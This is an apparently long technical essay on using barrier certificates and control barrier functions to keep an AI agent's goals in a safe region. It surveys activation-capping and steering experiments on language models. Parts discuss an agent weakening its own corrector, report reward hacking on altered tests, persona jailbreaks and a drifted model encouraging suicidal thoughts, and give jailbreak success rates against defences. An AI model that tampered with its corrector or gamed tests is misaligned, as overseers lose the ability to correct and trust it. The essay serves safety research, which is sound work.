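Suppose Model B has noise of strength 0.05 in each coordinate, the agent starts with V ≤ 0.09, and the designer wants it to stay in the disc V < 0.81. Inside the disc, y⁴ is at most V² and V is less than 1, so the generator of V is at most

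−2V(1 − V) + 0.005 ≤ 0.005.

Now stop the process when the state first leaves the disc. By time T, the expected value of V is at most 0.09 + 0.005T. If the state has left, V is 0.81, so the chance of leaving by time T is at most

(0.09 + 0.005T)/0.81.

At T = 10 this is 17 per cent. At T = 144 it reaches 100 per cent and gives no information.

The calculation drops the term −2V(1 − V), which is the pull towards the centre. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) gives a bound that uses it. Let B = V/0.81. Within the disc, 1 − V is at least 0.19, so the generator of B is at most −0.38B + 0.0062. By the paper's theorem, the chance of staying inside is then at least (1 − 1/9)e^(−0.0062T), where 1/9 is the largest starting value of B. The risk is therefore at most 16 per cent at T = 10 and 63 per cent at T = 144,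 and this bound approaches 100 per cent as T grows but never reaches it.

A steeper certificate helps far more. For V², the generator is 2V × [0.01 − 2V(1 − V)], which is positive only very close to the centre and never exceeds about 0.000025. Higher powers work even better. Steinhardt and Tedrake use exponential functions, which become large near the edge but rise very slowly on average at the centre.

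For B = e^(38V) − 1 in Model B, the generator is at most

38e^(38V) × (0.005 − 1.81V + 2V²).

The bracket is at most 0.005(1 − 38V), because it falls short of that bound by 2V(0.81 − V), which is never negative in the disc. Since (1 − z)e^z is never more than 1, setting z = 38V shows that the generator is at most 38 × 0.005 = 0.19. The inequality left to check is polynomial, with no exponential, which is how Steinhardt and Tedrake can still search with sums of squares.

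| Certificate | Risk by T = 10, at most | Risk by T = 144, at most |
|---|---|---|
| V | 17% | 100% |
| V, using the pull to the centre | 16% | 63% |
| V² | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| V⁴ | 0.0153% | 0.0155% |
| e^(38V) − 1 | 1 in 740 billion | 1 in 410 billion |

All five rows describe the same system, so the 17 per cent is high mainly because the first certificate is crude. The true risk is no greater than the figure in the last row. In principle, dynamic programming can compute the chance of staying safe by working backwards from the final moment, but *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) notes that this generally takes too much computation. Steinhardt and Tedrake contrast their approach with dividing the state space into cells, which reached its limit at about five to eight variables in a comparable heating problem. They solved a similar problem with ten variables.

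### What the certificate leaves out

The function V alone does not prove any of these bounds. *The Treachery of Certificates* (Neustroev, 2026) points out that the proof concerns a random process, and that defining this process requires four things: the function, the dynamics, the information available at each moment, and a rule for when to stop.

The dynamics include the strength of the noise. If the noise strength in Model B were 0.5 instead of 0.05, V would gain 0.5 per unit of time instead of 0.005, and the simplest bound would give no information after T = 1.44.

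The supermartingale condition has to hold given the whole history, and the calculation assumes that past noise reveals nothing about the next jolt. But if an agent reads a run of similar messages, one push towards the wrong goal may make another likely. The average push given that history would then not be zero, and V could rise faster than the rate calculated from the generator.

Without a stopping rule, the argument would also have to cover states outside the disc. The generator of V is about 24 at x = 0, y = 2, so no small constant bounds it there. Stopping the process at the edge of the disc freezes V before the state gets that far. The designer chooses the stopping rule, and the same V can work with several. The process could stop when V reaches 0.81, or only when the state enters the unsafe set, provided that the inequality for the generator still holds in the region between.

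### Sudden changes at random times

An agent's update rule may also switch without warning, for example when a new kind of task arrives. Prajna extends the generator to such systems by using a separate B for each update rule and adding a term for each possible switch. The term is the rate of the switch multiplied by the change in B it would cause.

In his example, two update rules each bring the state back to the origin when there is no noise, but the second takes it through the unsafe set on the way. The system is equally likely to start under either rule. With certificates of degree ten, the bound on the chance of reaching the unsafe set fell from 34.6 to 14.5 to 6.9 per cent as the rate of switching away from the second rule rose from 10 to 20 to 30. A system can therefore include an unsafe rule and still have a low chance of reaching the unsafe set, provided it soon switches away from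 that rule.

### Updates in steps

A state that moves in steps can jump over a barrier without landing on it, so a condition on the boundary alone is not enough. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) instead requires that if B is at most zero now, it is also at most zero after the update. By induction, a state that starts safe stays safe. If several next states are possible, because of an outside push or because the designer has only estimated the update rule, the condition must hold for the worst of them.

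A stricter version requires B at the next state to be at most α times its current value, where α is a constant from 0 to 1. This is the stepwise counterpart of the λ condition with a negative constant. For a fixed α, the search for B is also convex, which it is not under the weaker version.

A certificate for continuous motion may fail when the same rule is applied in steps. Suppose each update in Model B moves the state by 0.1 times its rate of change. At (0, 0.9) the rates are 1.8 and −0.171, so the next state is (0.18, 0.8829). There x² + y² = 0.8119, which is more than 0.9² = 0.81, so the state has left the disc of radius 0.9. This happens because each step follows a straight line, whereas continuous motion would curve round and inwards.

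In this case the state leaves the disc only briefly, because the next step brings x² + y² down to 0.799. With steps of 0.5, the state never returns. It goes from (0, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.81), and after five steps y has fallen below −7, where the cubic term drives it away faster and faster. Checking the same formula around the whole circle confirms that the disc is invariant again with steps of 0.09 or less.

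The certificate for Model A is much less sensitive. If x is at most 0.3, its rate is never positive, so a step never increases the weight. Steps longer than 2.5 cause a different problem, because they make small weights negative.

It is unclear which of these cases an agent resembles. One token may change very little, but a single edit to the agent's standing instructions could move its goals across the safe region. A certificate for such edits has to use the result of each edit, because a rate of change describes only small movements.

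Step-by-step updates also raise the degree of the polynomials. The stepwise condition evaluates B at the next state, so the degree of B is multiplied by the degree of the update rule. If B has degree 4 and the rule has degree 3, the continuous condition has degree 6 and the stepwise one has degree 12. With ten goal weights, the Gram matrix grows from 286 rows to 8,008.

With random noise, the condition applies to the expected value of B at the next state. Evaluating B at the expected next state is a mistake because it ignores the effect of B's curvature. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, add a correction for this. They also point out that if the noise has no maximum, a large enough jolt will eventually push the state out of any bounded region in one step. If the noise has a maximum, the designer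 can treat it as bounded pressure and may still be able to prove safety for all time.

For step-by-step updates, the theorem of Santoyo and colleagues allows the expected value of B to rise by a small amount β at each step. If B starts at γ or less, the chance of reaching the unsafe set within N steps is at most γ + βN. N can be very large for a language model. If each token counts as a step, β must be at most one ten-millionth to keep βN within 1 per cent over 100,000 tokens.

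Ville's inequality bounds the risk of leaving the safe region using only the average change in B, so it gives the same bound whether B moves in many tiny steps or a few enormous ones. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) instead uses Freedman's inequality, which accounts for the size and variance of each step and can give a tighter bound when no single step is large.

*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) relaxes the requirement that one function be a supermartingale at every step. In the k-inductive version, the function's expected value must not rise over k steps, but it may rise in between. This would suit an agent that drifts while it works and corrects itself every tenth step. The proof splits the steps into k interleaved sequences, applies Ville's inequality to each, and adds the risks. The interpolation-inspired version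 uses several related functions, which need not individually be supermartingales. Both versions can allow simpler certificates and better bounds on the chance of staying safe.

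## Correcting the goal state when it nears the boundary

In Model A, no boundary below the tipping point holds under a steady upward push of 0.05, so a better search for a certificate would not help. The designer has to change the system instead, for example by adding a correction that acts when the state nears the boundary. A *control barrier function* is a barrier function used to calculate that correction.

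### The smallest sufficient correction

Let u be the correction, a number or list of numbers that someone can choose afresh at each moment. The state then changes at the rate f + gu, where f is the original update rule and g describes how strongly each part of the correction moves each variable. B is a control barrier function if, at every state in the domain, some permitted u makes

rate of B ≤ −αB,

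where α is a positive constant. This is the λ condition with λ = −α, so the comparison argument still proves safety, provided that u satisfies the inequality at every moment. (In the general theory, α can be any increasing function of B that is zero when B is zero.)

Usually many corrections satisfy the inequality. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) uses optimization to choose among them. The standard choice is the one that changes the system's own behaviour least, which for goals means the smallest u. The state is known at any given moment, so B, its slopes, f and g are numbers and the inequality is linear in u. Minimizing the squared size of u under linear inequalities is a *quadratic program*, a convex problem that computers solve very quickly. Engineers have run controllers of this form 200 to 1,000 times a second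 on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

With one inequality, no solver is needed. Let p be the rate of B without a correction, and let q be the list of numbers for which the correction adds q₁u₁ + q₂u₂ + … to that rate. The excess over the permitted rate is s = p + αB. If s is zero or less, the smallest correction is zero. If s is positive, the correction has to lower the rate by s. Any part of u at right angles to q makes u larger without affecting the rate, so the best u is a negative multiple of q. The multiple that removes exactly s gives

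u = −(s/|q|²)q,

where |q|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in q.

Without corrections, the state in Model B can leave the disc of radius 1.1. With B = x² + y² − 1.21 and a correction available in each variable, the state (0, 1.1) has p = 0.508, q = (0, 2.2) and B = 0. The formula gives u = (0, −0.231), which cancels the rise in y. If corrections can be any size, the whole disc becomes invariant.

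If the corrector can change only x, then q is zero at (0, 1.1) and no correction of any size can keep the state inside. The corrector may still be able to limit y, because x affects how fast y changes. Let B = y − 0.9. Its rate of change, −2x − y + y³, does not contain u, but the rate of change of that rate does. The survey by Ames and colleagues describes exponential control barrier functions for such cases. The designer defines a second function, C = rate of B + βB, where β is a positive constant, and uses corrections to keep C at or below zero. The rate of B is then at most −βB, so B stays at or below zero.

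The agent must also start with C ≤ 0. For example, when x = −0.5 and y = 0.5, y is well below its limit but rising at a rate of 0.625, so the agent can start there only if β is at least 1.56.

### Model A under steady pressure

Let the weight x in Model A change at the rate x(1 − x)(x − 0.4) + 0.05 + u, and let B = x − 0.3 and α = 1. Then x may change at a rate of at most 0.3 − x.

| Weight x | Rate without correction | Highest permitted rate | Correction u |
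|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.29 | 0.027 | 0.01 | −0.017 |
| 0.3 | 0.029 | 0 | −0.029 |
| 0.35 | 0.039 | −0.05 | −0.089 |

The correction begins at about 0.275 and grows smoothly. A rule that acted only at the boundary would have to switch on suddenly, and Ames and colleagues (2016) warn that such rules can make a system chatter, switching rapidly on and off. Jumps in u would also break the Lipschitz condition that Nagumo's theorem needs. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) give conditions under which the quadratic program's solution satisfies the Lipschitz condition.

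In the last row of the table, the weight has already passed the limit, perhaps after an unexpected disturbance. The inequality then requires B to fall, so the correction brings the weight back, but it must be about three times as strong as at the boundary.

The same pull limits how far the weight overshoots when the corrector's estimate of the pressure is wrong. Suppose the estimate is zero. At 0.3 the corrector does nothing, because without pressure the weight would fall on its own. The actual pressure then pushes the weight past the limit. Above about 0.32 the corrector starts to pull, and the weight settles at 0.35, where the intended fall of 0.05 balances the pressure. With α = 5 it settles at 0.31.

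### Choosing α

The constant α determines how fast B may approach zero. A small α makes the correction start early, while a large one delays it until the goals are close to the limit. In Model A, the correction starts at a weight of about 0.208 with α = 0.2 and about 0.297 with α = 10. At a weight of 0.3, the correction needed is 0.029 in both cases because αB is zero.

A large α also requires frequent updates. Suppose the corrector acts and the weight changes once per unit of time. At a weight of 0.29 with α = 10, the permitted rate is 0.1, so the corrector makes no change and the weight moves to 0.317, past the limit of 0.3. With α = 1, the corrector limits the step to 0.01 and the weight lands exactly on 0.3.

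With any of these values, the pressure eventually carries the weight up to 0.3, where it stays for as long as a correction of −0.029 continues. If the corrector stops while the pressure goes on, the weight passes the tipping point in less than three units of time. *Control barrier functions* can therefore introduce resting points that nobody wanted. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies these, along with closed loops and trajectories that run off without limit. (A *safety filter* is a corrector that changes another controller's commands only as needed.)

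Making the smallest correction at each moment can require more correction in the long run. An alternative is the rule u = −0.1x, which acts all the time. At the boundary, x = 0.3, it gives −0.03, just enough to hold the weight there. But a weight that starts near zero settles at about 0.175, where the unintended goal fades fastest by itself and the steady correction is only 0.0175. The rule therefore changes the goals even when they are well inside the safe region, but its long-run correction is about 40 per cent smaller than the one needed at the boundary. Because the rule is a polynomial, an ordinary sum-of-squares search can also check the corrected system.

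### When the correction is limited

Suppose the correction can never exceed 0.02 in either direction. Holding a boundary at 0.3 requires a correction of 0.029, so the corrector cannot hold it. At full strength, the corrector reduces the effective pressure from 0.05 to 0.03. It can therefore hold only boundaries where the weight would fall at 0.03 or faster without the pressure, which are those between about 0.124 and 0.231.

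A weight of 0.25 is below the designer's limit of 0.3, but even full correction can't stop it from rising. It rises at about 0.002, and the rise gets faster. The earlier corrector first acts at 0.275, which is too late. To keep the weight below 0.3, the designer must choose a boundary no higher than 0.231 and correct the weight before it gets there. With a cap below about 0.0175, no boundary below the tipping point would hold.

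Whether a region can be made invariant therefore depends on the available correction. A designer who considers only which goals are acceptable may choose a safe region that no available correction can enforce.

The cap also restricts α. For a boundary at 0.2, α = 0.1 would require a correction of −0.03 at x = 0, which exceeds the cap even though the weight is about as safe there as it can be. Any α from 0.15 to 1 avoids this.

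With many variables, finding an enforceable region is hard. The survey by Ames and colleagues describes a method that starts from a fixed emergency manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving. For each state, the designer works out the worst point the system would reach if it performed the manoeuvre from there. The region consists of the states for which this worst point is acceptable. In Model A the manoeuvre is full correction, and the region is all weights up to 0.231, because from these starting points the weight never exceeds 0.3.

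*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that looks ahead for only a limited time, within which the manoeuvre must bring the system into a small region already known to be safe. If that region is x ≤ 0.2 in Model A, a weight of 0.22 takes about 14 units of time to reach it under full correction, and weights nearer 0.231 take much longer. A shorter look-ahead therefore certifies a smaller region.

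Flight tests of the method used a modified F-16 fighter, with a module placed between the pilot and the flight controls. The module passes the pilot's commands through unchanged when the aircraft is well inside the safe region, and blends in more and more of a backup manoeuvre as the aircraft nears the edge. This blending avoids calculating the slopes of the barrier function, which takes too much computation for a full aircraft model. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the module kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and position, including when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

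### Several limits at once

A designer will probably want to limit several goal weights. Each limit has its own barrier function and adds one inequality to the quadratic program. If some u satisfies all the inequalities at every state, the region where all the limits hold is invariant.

Sometimes a correction that satisfies every limit is guaranteed to exist. Suppose the weight in Model A must stay between 0.1 and 0.3. With α = 1 for both limits, its corrected rate must be between 0.1 − x and 0.3 − x. This range is always 0.2 wide, so a suitable u exists. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025) prove a general form of this result in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*. Upper and lower limits on several quantities never conflict if there are as many corrections as quantities, the corrections can steer each quantity independently, and they can be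 as large as necessary.

Conflicts can arise when one correction must enforce two limits. Suppose the designer also wants the weight z of an intended goal to stay at or above 0.5, and the only available correction, u, moves x and z equally. If x is at 0.3 and rising at 0.029, u must be at most −0.029. If z is at 0.5 and falling at 0.01, u must be at least 0.01. No value of u satisfies both. A second correction that affected only z would resolve the conflict.

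Checking the requirements in pairs is not enough when there are two or more corrections. For example, u₁ ≥ 0.01, u₂ ≥ 0.01 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0.015 are compatible in pairs but not all together. Cohen and colleagues give an exact test. Each requirement becomes an expression that must be at least zero, here u₁ − 0.01, u₂ − 0.01 and 0.015 − u₁ − u₂. The requirements conflict if some combination of these expressions with non-negative weights cancels every u and leaves a negative number. Adding these three leaves −0.005, so they conflict.

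This test covers a single state, but the designer needs to know that no conflict occurs anywhere. Tan and Dimarogonas (2022), in *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems*, cover the region with small cubes. At the centre of each cube, their algorithm calculates the largest margin by which a permitted correction can satisfy all the inequalities. A negative margin proves a conflict. A positive margin also guarantees compatibility at nearby states, because the inequalities change at a limited rate. The algorithm subdivides any part of a cube that this guarantee does not cover.

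In Model A with a boundary at 0.2, α = 1 and the cap of 0.02, the margin at x = 0.1 is 0.097. It shrinks by at most 1.04 for each unit that x moves, so this one calculation covers every weight from about 0.007 to 0.193. Near 0.2, the margin is only 0.002, so each calculation covers a much smaller interval.

A negative answer from this algorithm is conclusive, unlike a failed sum-of-squares search. But the number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of variables, so dividing each of 20 goal weights into ten intervals would produce 10²⁰ cubes. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses linear programs to certify compatibility for linear systems with limited corrections.

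When requirements conflict, the designer can decide in advance which ones can be relaxed. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues does this for cruise control, where the driver may set a speed higher than that of the car in front. The program must satisfy the safe-distance inequality, but it may miss the speed target, with a penalty that grows with the size of the miss. For an agent, the speed target might correspond to moving the goals back to their intended values, and the safe distance to keeping them in the safe region. This approach works only if the safety limits can all be met at once. Wang and colleagues keep both requirements strict and search for a smaller region where both can be met.

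### What the correction could be, and who applies it

On an aircraft, u is a movement of the controls. For an agent's goals, u could be at least three things, each with a different g.

The most direct correction is to edit the stored weights, which a designer can do after building the goal state explicitly, as Reverdy and colleagues did for their patrol robot. The edit changes the goal state in a jump, so the proof must use the stepwise condition.

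A second possible correction is a training signal that nudges the agent's parameters while it learns. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) cites optimization work that already uses control barrier functions to design *gradient flows*, continuous versions of the small steps that training takes to reduce an error. But a language model has no labelled parameter for each goal, so its developers would have to measure how a given signal moves each goal weight. One signal would probably move several weights at once, which can create conflicts.

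The third is a change to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. Researchers have already tried this to keep a language model's output safe. The change lasts only while someone applies it, so they would have to keep applying it for as long as the pressure continued.

All three need an estimate of the goal state and a good model of f and g. This is an obstacle even in robotics. Singletary (2022), in *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems*, says that control barrier functions are used less in the real world than the theory's popularity would suggest, partly because they need a very accurate model.

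A person could occasionally edit an agent's stored goals, but correcting them at every step would need a program, either part of the agent or separate from it. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues built a separate one, a small language model that monitors a larger agent and replaces actions likely to lead to harm. This model can supervise different agents without access to their parameters. It corrects an agent's actions but not its goals, so an agent with a bad goal would keep pursuing it.

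### An agent that can alter its corrector

An agent that can edit its own memory or code may also be able to edit its corrector. The proof assumes that the calculated u reaches the goal state, and it does not cover an agent that reduces u, delays it or feeds the corrector false readings. The F-16 flights did not test tampering with the module, because the pilot tried to break the limits only through the ordinary controls.

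If the agent can affect the corrector, the model must include the corrector. In Model A, let k be the corrector's strength, from 1 when it is intact to 0 when it is disabled, and suppose it can apply a correction of at most 0.05k. Keeping the weight x from crossing the boundary at 0.3 takes a correction of 0.029, so k must be at least 0.58. Suppose the unintended goal leads the agent to weaken the corrector, so that k falls at the rate 0.01x. With x resting at 0.3, k falls by 0.003 per unit of time and drops from 1 to 0.58 after 140 units, after which x crosses the boundary. A certificate for x alone would miss this, but the boundary check on the larger system finds it immediately, because k is still falling when it reaches 0.58.

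The designer could restore the guarantee by having someone repair the corrector at a rate of at least 0.003. If the agent can interfere with the repairs, the model must include them too, and so on. This regress can end with a part that the agent cannot change, such as a corrector on a separate computer it cannot access. It can also end if the agent has no tendency to tamper while its goals are in the safe region. In the example, k would then stay at 1 whenever x is at most 0.3, and the combined region would be invariant.

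That second option relies on a claim about how the agent behaves towards its corrector, and the claim must hold at every state in the region. This claim is harder to justify than one about the weights alone, because an agent with acceptable goals may still have reasons to remove a corrector, for instance if the corrections slow its work.

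## Experiments that confine a language model's internal state

Researchers have changed the activations of language models to stop them from slipping out of character, cheating on tests and producing harmful text, sometimes with large effects. None of these experiments includes a state that represents the model's goals, so their relevance to goals depends on what each one keeps within bounds.

### Hidden states and directions

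A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the token's hidden state, a list of numbers that reflects the token and the text before it. The hidden state after the last layer determines the probability of each possible next token.

A *direction* is a list of numbers, the same length as the hidden state, whose squares add up to 1. A hidden state's coordinate along a direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If a hidden state had only two numbers, (3, 4), its coordinate along the direction (0.6, 0.8) would be 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Adding the direction to the state gives (3.6, 4.8), whose coordinate is 6. Researchers call this kind of change *steering* and have found directions that control traits such as flattery and refusing requests.

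### One direction for staying in character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's internal state that shows whether the model is behaving as the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be or playing another character. They studied three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers listed 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions to play it, which gave 1,200 answers. The researchers used another language model to judge whether the model had played the role in each answer, and discarded the answers where it had not. They then averaged the hidden states at the middle layer over the remaining answers to get a list of numbers for each role. They made a similar list for the model's ordinary behaviour.

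The direction along which the roles differed most was nearly the same in all three models. Characters such as the bard and the ghost lay towards one end, and roles such as the reviewer and the consultant lay towards the other, with the ordinary assistant close to that end. The *Assistant Axis* is a simpler direction that points roughly the same way, calculated as the average for the ordinary assistant minus the average for the roles that the model fully played.

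Steering along the axis changes the models' behaviour. When the researchers pushed Qwen, playing an economist, away from the assistant end and asked where it came from, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Pushing the models towards the assistant end made them less likely to comply with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's safety training.

### Which conversations move the coordinate

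To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each lasting up to 15 turns. The coordinate stayed in the assistant's range when the user wanted help with coding or writing. It drifted far towards the other end when the user sought emotional support or discussed the nature of AI. The same pattern appeared in all three models tested, whichever model played the user.

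The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next answer's position on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on its previous position, although the message itself depends on the conversation so far.

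This makes an update rule hard to write. In Model A, the weight changes according to its present value, with outside pressure added. Here the change seems to come mostly from outside input, so a barrier certificate would need a limit on what users can say.

In one conversation, Qwen had taken on the role of a broker who arranges insider trading, and its coordinate had dropped. A series of requests for ordinary explanations returned the coordinate to the assistant's range, and Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

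Coding may not always keep a model in character. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 23 frontier models in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mainly in their tone and in how they described themselves. A single reminder largely reversed the drift, but shortening the session record did not reliably do so. Both results may be right, because a long session of agent work differs from a 15-turn chat and the studies measured drift differently.

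### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues used *activation capping* to keep the coordinate in its usual range. If the coordinate p is below a threshold τ, the method adds (τ − p) times the direction, which raises the coordinate to τ. Otherwise it changes nothing. With τ = 6, the state (3, 4) in the earlier example would become (3.6, 4.8). They set τ close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. Capping had a useful effect only when applied to several layers, so they used it on eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, at every token.

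The researchers tested capping with 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a jailbreak that asks the model to adopt a persona. Capping reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without reducing overall performance on four tests, which covered following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The jailbreaks had originally succeeded between 65 and 89 per cent of the time, so between a quarter and just over a third would still work after a 60 per cent cut. The researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on these tests, so the results may look slightly better than they would on new ones.

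They also replayed some troubling conversations with the cap in place. In one, Llama had drifted into encouraging a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. The capped model's answers treated those thoughts as signs of serious distress and suggested that the user seek contact with other people.

In barrier terms, B is τ − p, a polynomial of degree one. Capping makes B at most zero whatever it was before, so the bound holds at the capped layers. The proof doesn't require an update rule, because capping overwrites the coordinate each time. The same method would work in Model A, where a program that reset x to 0.3 whenever it rose higher would enforce the limit under any pressure, even if the formula for the rate of change were unknown.

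That bound would be valuable in Model A, where x is the weight on the unintended goal, but the assistant coordinate is only loosely related to harm. When Lu and colleagues asked a model to play a role and then asked it a harmful question, the correlation between its first position on the axis and its rate of harmful responses was between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis and treats it only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction for the assistant's persona.

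Bounding one coordinate also does not limit the others. If a program holds x between −0.1 and 0.1 in Model B and y starts at 1.2, y rises at a rate of at least 0.328, and the rate increases as y grows. The goal state keeps moving away from the intended one while x stays in its band. In Qwen, about ten more layers also process each hidden state after the last cap, and capping does not limit what they compute.

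### A direction for cheating

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most relevant to goals. *Reward hacking* means scoring well in a way the developers did not intend, such as passing a faulty test by writing the expected answers into the program. An agent that does this appears to put passing the test ahead of doing the task, much as an agent in Model A can come to pursue an unintended goal.

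In one experiment, researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B problems from ImpossibleBench, a public benchmark whose creators altered the tests of existing programming problems so that a model could pass them only by cheating. Using records of earlier attempts, they compared the model's hidden states in passages where it was cheating with those in passages where it explicitly declined to. They took the difference as a direction and capped the hidden state's coordinate along it. They computed the direction from only 24 records because each attempt took about three hours to generate.

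| Method | Altered problems on which it cheated |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% |
| Written principles in the prompt | 2% |
| Capping | 3% or lower |
| Adding a specially optimized direction to every token | 0% |

The model solved 75 per cent of the unaltered problems without intervention, and capping did not significantly change that share. But capping did no better than the written principles. Meek and colleagues expect such instructions to become less effective over long sessions, and they value capping because it alters the hidden state only when the coordinate passes the threshold.

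The methods also reduced reward hacking on written questions outside programming, but the researchers had to choose new thresholds because the coordinate's values were distributed differently there. A designer therefore could not assume that one boundary would work for every kind of task.

The direction also seems to represent more than cheating on tests, because when the researchers steered along it while the model wrote short stories, the characters lied more often. The experiment used one model and one main set of problems. It measured how often the agent cheated rather than how much weight the agent gave to passing tests, and it leaves open whether any single direction can represent that weight.

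### Classifiers as barriers

*BarrierSteer* applies control barrier functions directly to hidden states. The researchers collected each model's responses to prompts designed to draw out harmful text, and a separate program labelled each response safe or unsafe. Every token received the label of its response, so even harmless words in an unsafe response were labelled unsafe. This gave about 2.75 million labelled hidden states for each model, all from layer 20.

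They then trained four small neural networks, B₁ to B₄, as classifiers. Training encourages all four values to be at most zero on safe states and at least one to be positive on unsafe states. (The paper uses the opposite signs.)

When the model processes a new token, its hidden state moves from h₀, the state for the previous token, to h₁. If every B is at most zero at h₁, the method leaves h₁ unchanged. Otherwise, it solves a quadratic program to find the movement u closest to h₁ − h₀ that keeps each B's rate of change at or below −αB, and replaces h₁ with h₀ + u.

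With one barrier, the program has a direct formula like the one given earlier for the smallest correction. To make use of this, the researchers merge the four classifiers into one:

merged B = (1/κ) ln(e^(κB₁) + e^(κB₂) + e^(κB₃) + e^(κB₄)).

The merged value is always larger than each of the four classifier values, so if it is at most zero, they all are. A smaller constant κ raises the merged value, which makes the test stricter. For example, if there were only two classifiers and both gave −0.1, the merged value would be −0.093 with κ = 100 but 0.593 with κ = 1, which would mark the state as unsafe even though both classifiers mark it as safe.

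The researchers tested the method on harmful requests not used in training. The table gives percentages before and after correction. The first column of results averages nine standard attacks, and the second covers an attack that adapts to the defence.

| Model | Standard attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | Knowledge score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
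| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

Standard attacks almost always fail after correction, but adaptive ones still succeed about half the time against Gemma, though this rate varied widely between runs. Qwen2-1.5B's mathematics score falls by almost half after correction, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the method preserves the models' abilities. A much weaker correction lowered the score just as much, as did three other methods of changing the hidden state, so the strength of the correction does not explain the loss.

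The paper's main text gives α as 0.01 for the whole table, but its appendix shows that the results for every model except Qwen2-1.5B used α = 0.1. With α = 0.01, adaptive attacks succeeded against Gemma 73 per cent of the time, no less often than with no defence.

The results seem to depend partly on how the hidden state is corrected. In another test on Gemma, the researchers used the trained classifiers only to decide when to apply a fixed change to the hidden state. Standard attacks then succeeded 18.2 per cent of the time with one type of fixed change and 12.5 per cent with another, compared with zero for the full method.

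The method is also fast. Each correction takes 2.4 milliseconds, and generating a set of test responses with Qwen2-1.5B took 39 seconds with the method and 35 without it. An earlier method, which uses flat boundaries and searches for each correction step by step, took 102 seconds. Merging saves more time as the number of barriers grows. With 60 barriers, a correction took about 9 milliseconds with merging and 275 when the program handled each barrier separately.

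### Merging fourteen barriers

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as fraud and violence, and used them on Qwen2-1.5B. Without correction, 22.8 per cent of the model's responses were harmful. This fell to an average of 4.7 per cent with a single barrier and 0.9 per cent with all 14 merged.

This is weaker evidence for combining barriers than it appears, because the experiment used κ = 0.01. With 14 classifiers, the merged value is then at least (ln 14)/0.01, or about 264, above their average output. It can be zero or less only if that average is below about −264, and nothing in the training pushes the outputs that far below zero. The experiment also used α = 1, which requires the merged value to fall by its full amount in one step, so the program makes very strong corrections whenever it acts.

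With κ = 5, the merged value exceeds the largest output by at most about 0.53, so it follows the classifiers much more closely. The harmful rate at this setting was 9.0 per cent, worse than the average for a single barrier. The researchers say a small κ succeeds because it takes more of the barriers into account, but some of the gain may come from stronger corrections.

The results for this experiment cover only harmful responses, so they do not show how much the corrections reduce the model's usefulness. The reduction could be large, since in the earlier tests on the same model, setting α to 1 made it refuse 77 per cent of harmless prompts and lowered its knowledge score from 55.7 to 37.8.

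### What the theorem guarantees

*BarrierSteer* includes a theorem that the region where the merged B is at most zero is locally invariant. The theorem assumes the hidden state moves exactly as the correction specifies, so in the notation used for corrections, f is zero and g leaves u unchanged.

Invariance is easy to prove for such a system. Wherever the slopes of B are not all zero, some movement of the hidden state lowers B as fast as the inequality requires, so almost any smooth function can serve as B. If the classifiers had learned to detect poetry instead of harm, the theorem would still hold, and the method would keep the hidden state away from poetry.

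The guarantee therefore depends entirely on the classifiers. The researchers acknowledge this and say that the method gives no worst-case guarantee of safe text. They also note that a hidden state the classifiers accept can still lead to unsafe text, because later layers and the choice of tokens also affect the output. The proof does not include the real process that produces the next hidden state.

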